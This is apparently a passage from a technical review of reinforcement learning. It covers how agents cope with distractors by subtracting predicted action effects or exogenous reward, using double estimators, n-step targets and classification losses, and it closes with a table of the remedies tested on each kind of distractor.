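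In a grid world with 30 randomly placed moving distractors, a linear readout of the predicted action effects explained 73% of the variation in the agent's movement with the subtraction and none without it. The subtraction also worked on other researchers' trained models without further training. However, it doesn't cancel distractors that respond to the agent's actions, such as a bird that flies off when the agent moves. When Li and colleagues made the distractors follow the actions, the readout failed.

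The benefit for control is less certain. A planner in the grid world reached its goal 92% to 93% of the time with the divided model and 57% with a standard one, but Li and colleagues attribute the gain to separate predictions for the scene and the action, not to the subtraction. On simulated robots, returns fell in five of six combinations of agent and task when they built the division into two existing agents, RePo and TIA. The subtraction can recover the agent's own effect from a model, but the experiments don't show that it improves a value function.

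### Removing reward that the agent cannot influence

The same kind of subtraction is useful for rewards. Suppose each reward is the sum of a part that the agent affects and a part that depends only on an exogenous state x:

r = r_end(e, a) + r_exo(x)

Dietterich and colleagues' split of V implies that subtracting r_exo from each reward changes every action's value in a state by the same amount, so the order of the actions stays the same.

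The variance of the return changes as well. Writing G_end and G_exo for the two parts of the return,

Var(G) = Var(G_end) + Var(G_exo) + 2 Cov(G_end, G_exo)

Subtracting the exogenous part of the return reduces the variance to Var(G_end) if Var(G_exo) + 2 Cov(G_end, G_exo) is positive, as it always is when the two parts are independent. If the parts are negatively correlated, subtraction can increase the variance. For example, if Var(G_end) is 9, Var(G_exo) is 4 and the covariance is −3, the total variance is 7, and subtracting the exogenous part raises it to 9.

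In Key-to-Door, the agent can't influence how many apples there are, but it can decide whether to collect them. Subtracting the apple reward it receives would therefore make collecting apples pointless. Subtracting 5 points for every apple that is available leaves the incentive intact. If the agent collects nearly all the apples, this also removes most of the noise. In the earlier single-choice example, the results would be:

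| Share of apple variance removed | Variance left | Episodes to match one without apples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 630 | 80 |
| 90% | 63 | 9 |
| 99% | 6.3 | 2 |

The same change lets Q-learning use a larger step size and so learn faster. If rewards are random with variance σ², an estimate of their average made with a fixed step size α eventually has a variance of about ασ²/(2 − α). Keeping this variance at 1 requires a step size of about 0.003 when σ² is 630, but about 0.03 when σ² is 63.

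A policy-gradient agent often subtracts a critic's estimate from the return, which also reduces variance. But an estimate made in phase 1 can't account for apples that the agent hasn't seen yet. Subtracting the exogenous reward as it arrives can remove the variance that those apples add. Temporal Value Transport instead bypasses the apples by sending the value at the door directly back to the moment when the agent picked up the key.

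In practice, someone has to identify the exogenous variables, and Dietterich and colleagues proposed algorithms that do this from data. A mistake can change the best policy. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step and the episode ends if it falls. The agent can't influence the clock, but it can influence how long the episode lasts. If a regression on the clock subtracts 1.2 points per step, the robot gets -0.2 points for each step it stays upright, and falling becomes the better choice. If the episode length were fixed, subtracting the same amount would not change the best policy.

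Removing exogenous reward also leaves a distractor feature in the observation. It helps with that feature only by making the rewards less noisy, which reduces chance correlations between the feature and the rewards.

### Changing the targets

The maximum over noisy estimates is too high on average, by about 1.8 in the earlier example with 18 equally good actions. A double estimator uses one critic to choose the action and another to evaluate it. If the critics' errors are independent, the estimate for the chosen action is right on average, because the errors that affected the first critic's choice don't affect the second critic's estimate.

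Two critics trained on the same data will share some errors, including any caused by a distractor that happened to correlate with reward. If half the variance of each critic's errors is shared, the remaining bias is half of 1.8, or about 0.9. Averaging many critics has a similar limit. With ten critics and half the variance shared, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to about 0.74, and even an infinite number of critics would only reduce it to about 0.71. So these methods reduce errors that differ between critics, but not errors that a distractor causes in all of them.

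Summing the rewards of n steps before bootstrapping can reduce a different error. In the earlier example of a slow distractor that shares a hidden cause with the current reward but has no correlation with later rewards, the weight becomes

w = 0.2 / [1 − (γρ)ⁿ]

With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.95, the weight on the distractor is about 3.4 for one-step targets, 1.2 for three-step targets and 0.44 for ten-step targets. The best weight here is the Monte Carlo weight, 0.2. Longer targets add noise from the additional rewards, and data from an older policy may no longer match what the current one would do. DrQ-v2, an image-based agent, combines n-step targets with augmentation, so its overall results can't show how much each change contributes.

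Another option is to replace regression with classification, as Farebrother and colleagues did in 2024. The network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, such as 0, 10 and 20, and its estimate is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. In the simplest version, a target of 13 becomes a probability of 0.7 for 10 and 0.3 for 20. Training reduces the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the network's.

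Replacing squared error with classification makes no difference for a lookup table trained to convergence on fixed targets. The learned probabilities are the average of the target probabilities, so the estimate is still the average target, including all the noise from the apples. A neural network may still benefit, because the gradient at each output is the difference between two probabilities, so its size never exceeds 1. With squared error, the gradient grows with the size of the error, so one episode with unusually many apples can disturb the network much more. But classification doesn't remove a correlation between a cue and the target, so the probabilities can depend on a scoreboard as easily as a single estimate can.

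### Which remedies have been tested on which distractors

The experiments cover some kinds of distractor much better than others:

| Distractor | Remedy tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that is new at every step | Filtering the network's input connections | TD3's return on Humanoid rose from 817 to 4,968 |
| Noise that is new at every step | Predicting next features, with layer normalisation | DeepMDP averaged 790 over six tasks in Luo and colleagues' study |
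| Backgrounds that appear only in testing | SVEA, MaDi, SGQN and PQDA | Average returns of about 460 to 900, against 130 to 140 for SAC |
| Changing backgrounds, colours and camera positions | VIBES | 701, against 277 for DreamerV3, according to Freed and colleagues |
| A mixture that included mimicking and reward-correlated signals | Interventional test | Matched an agent with only the true inputs in 11 of 12 settings |
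| Confounded signals | Interventional test | Selected inputs accurately, but no agent trained on the selection |
| Irrelevant pairings that changed after training | Altered training transitions (RSC-SAC) | Kept 85% to 103% of SAC's original return on four tasks |
| Signals that follow the agent's actions | Subtracting the average over actions | Failed in Li and colleagues' tests |
| Distractor rewards | Temporal Value Transport | Learned to fetch the key at the full apple variance |
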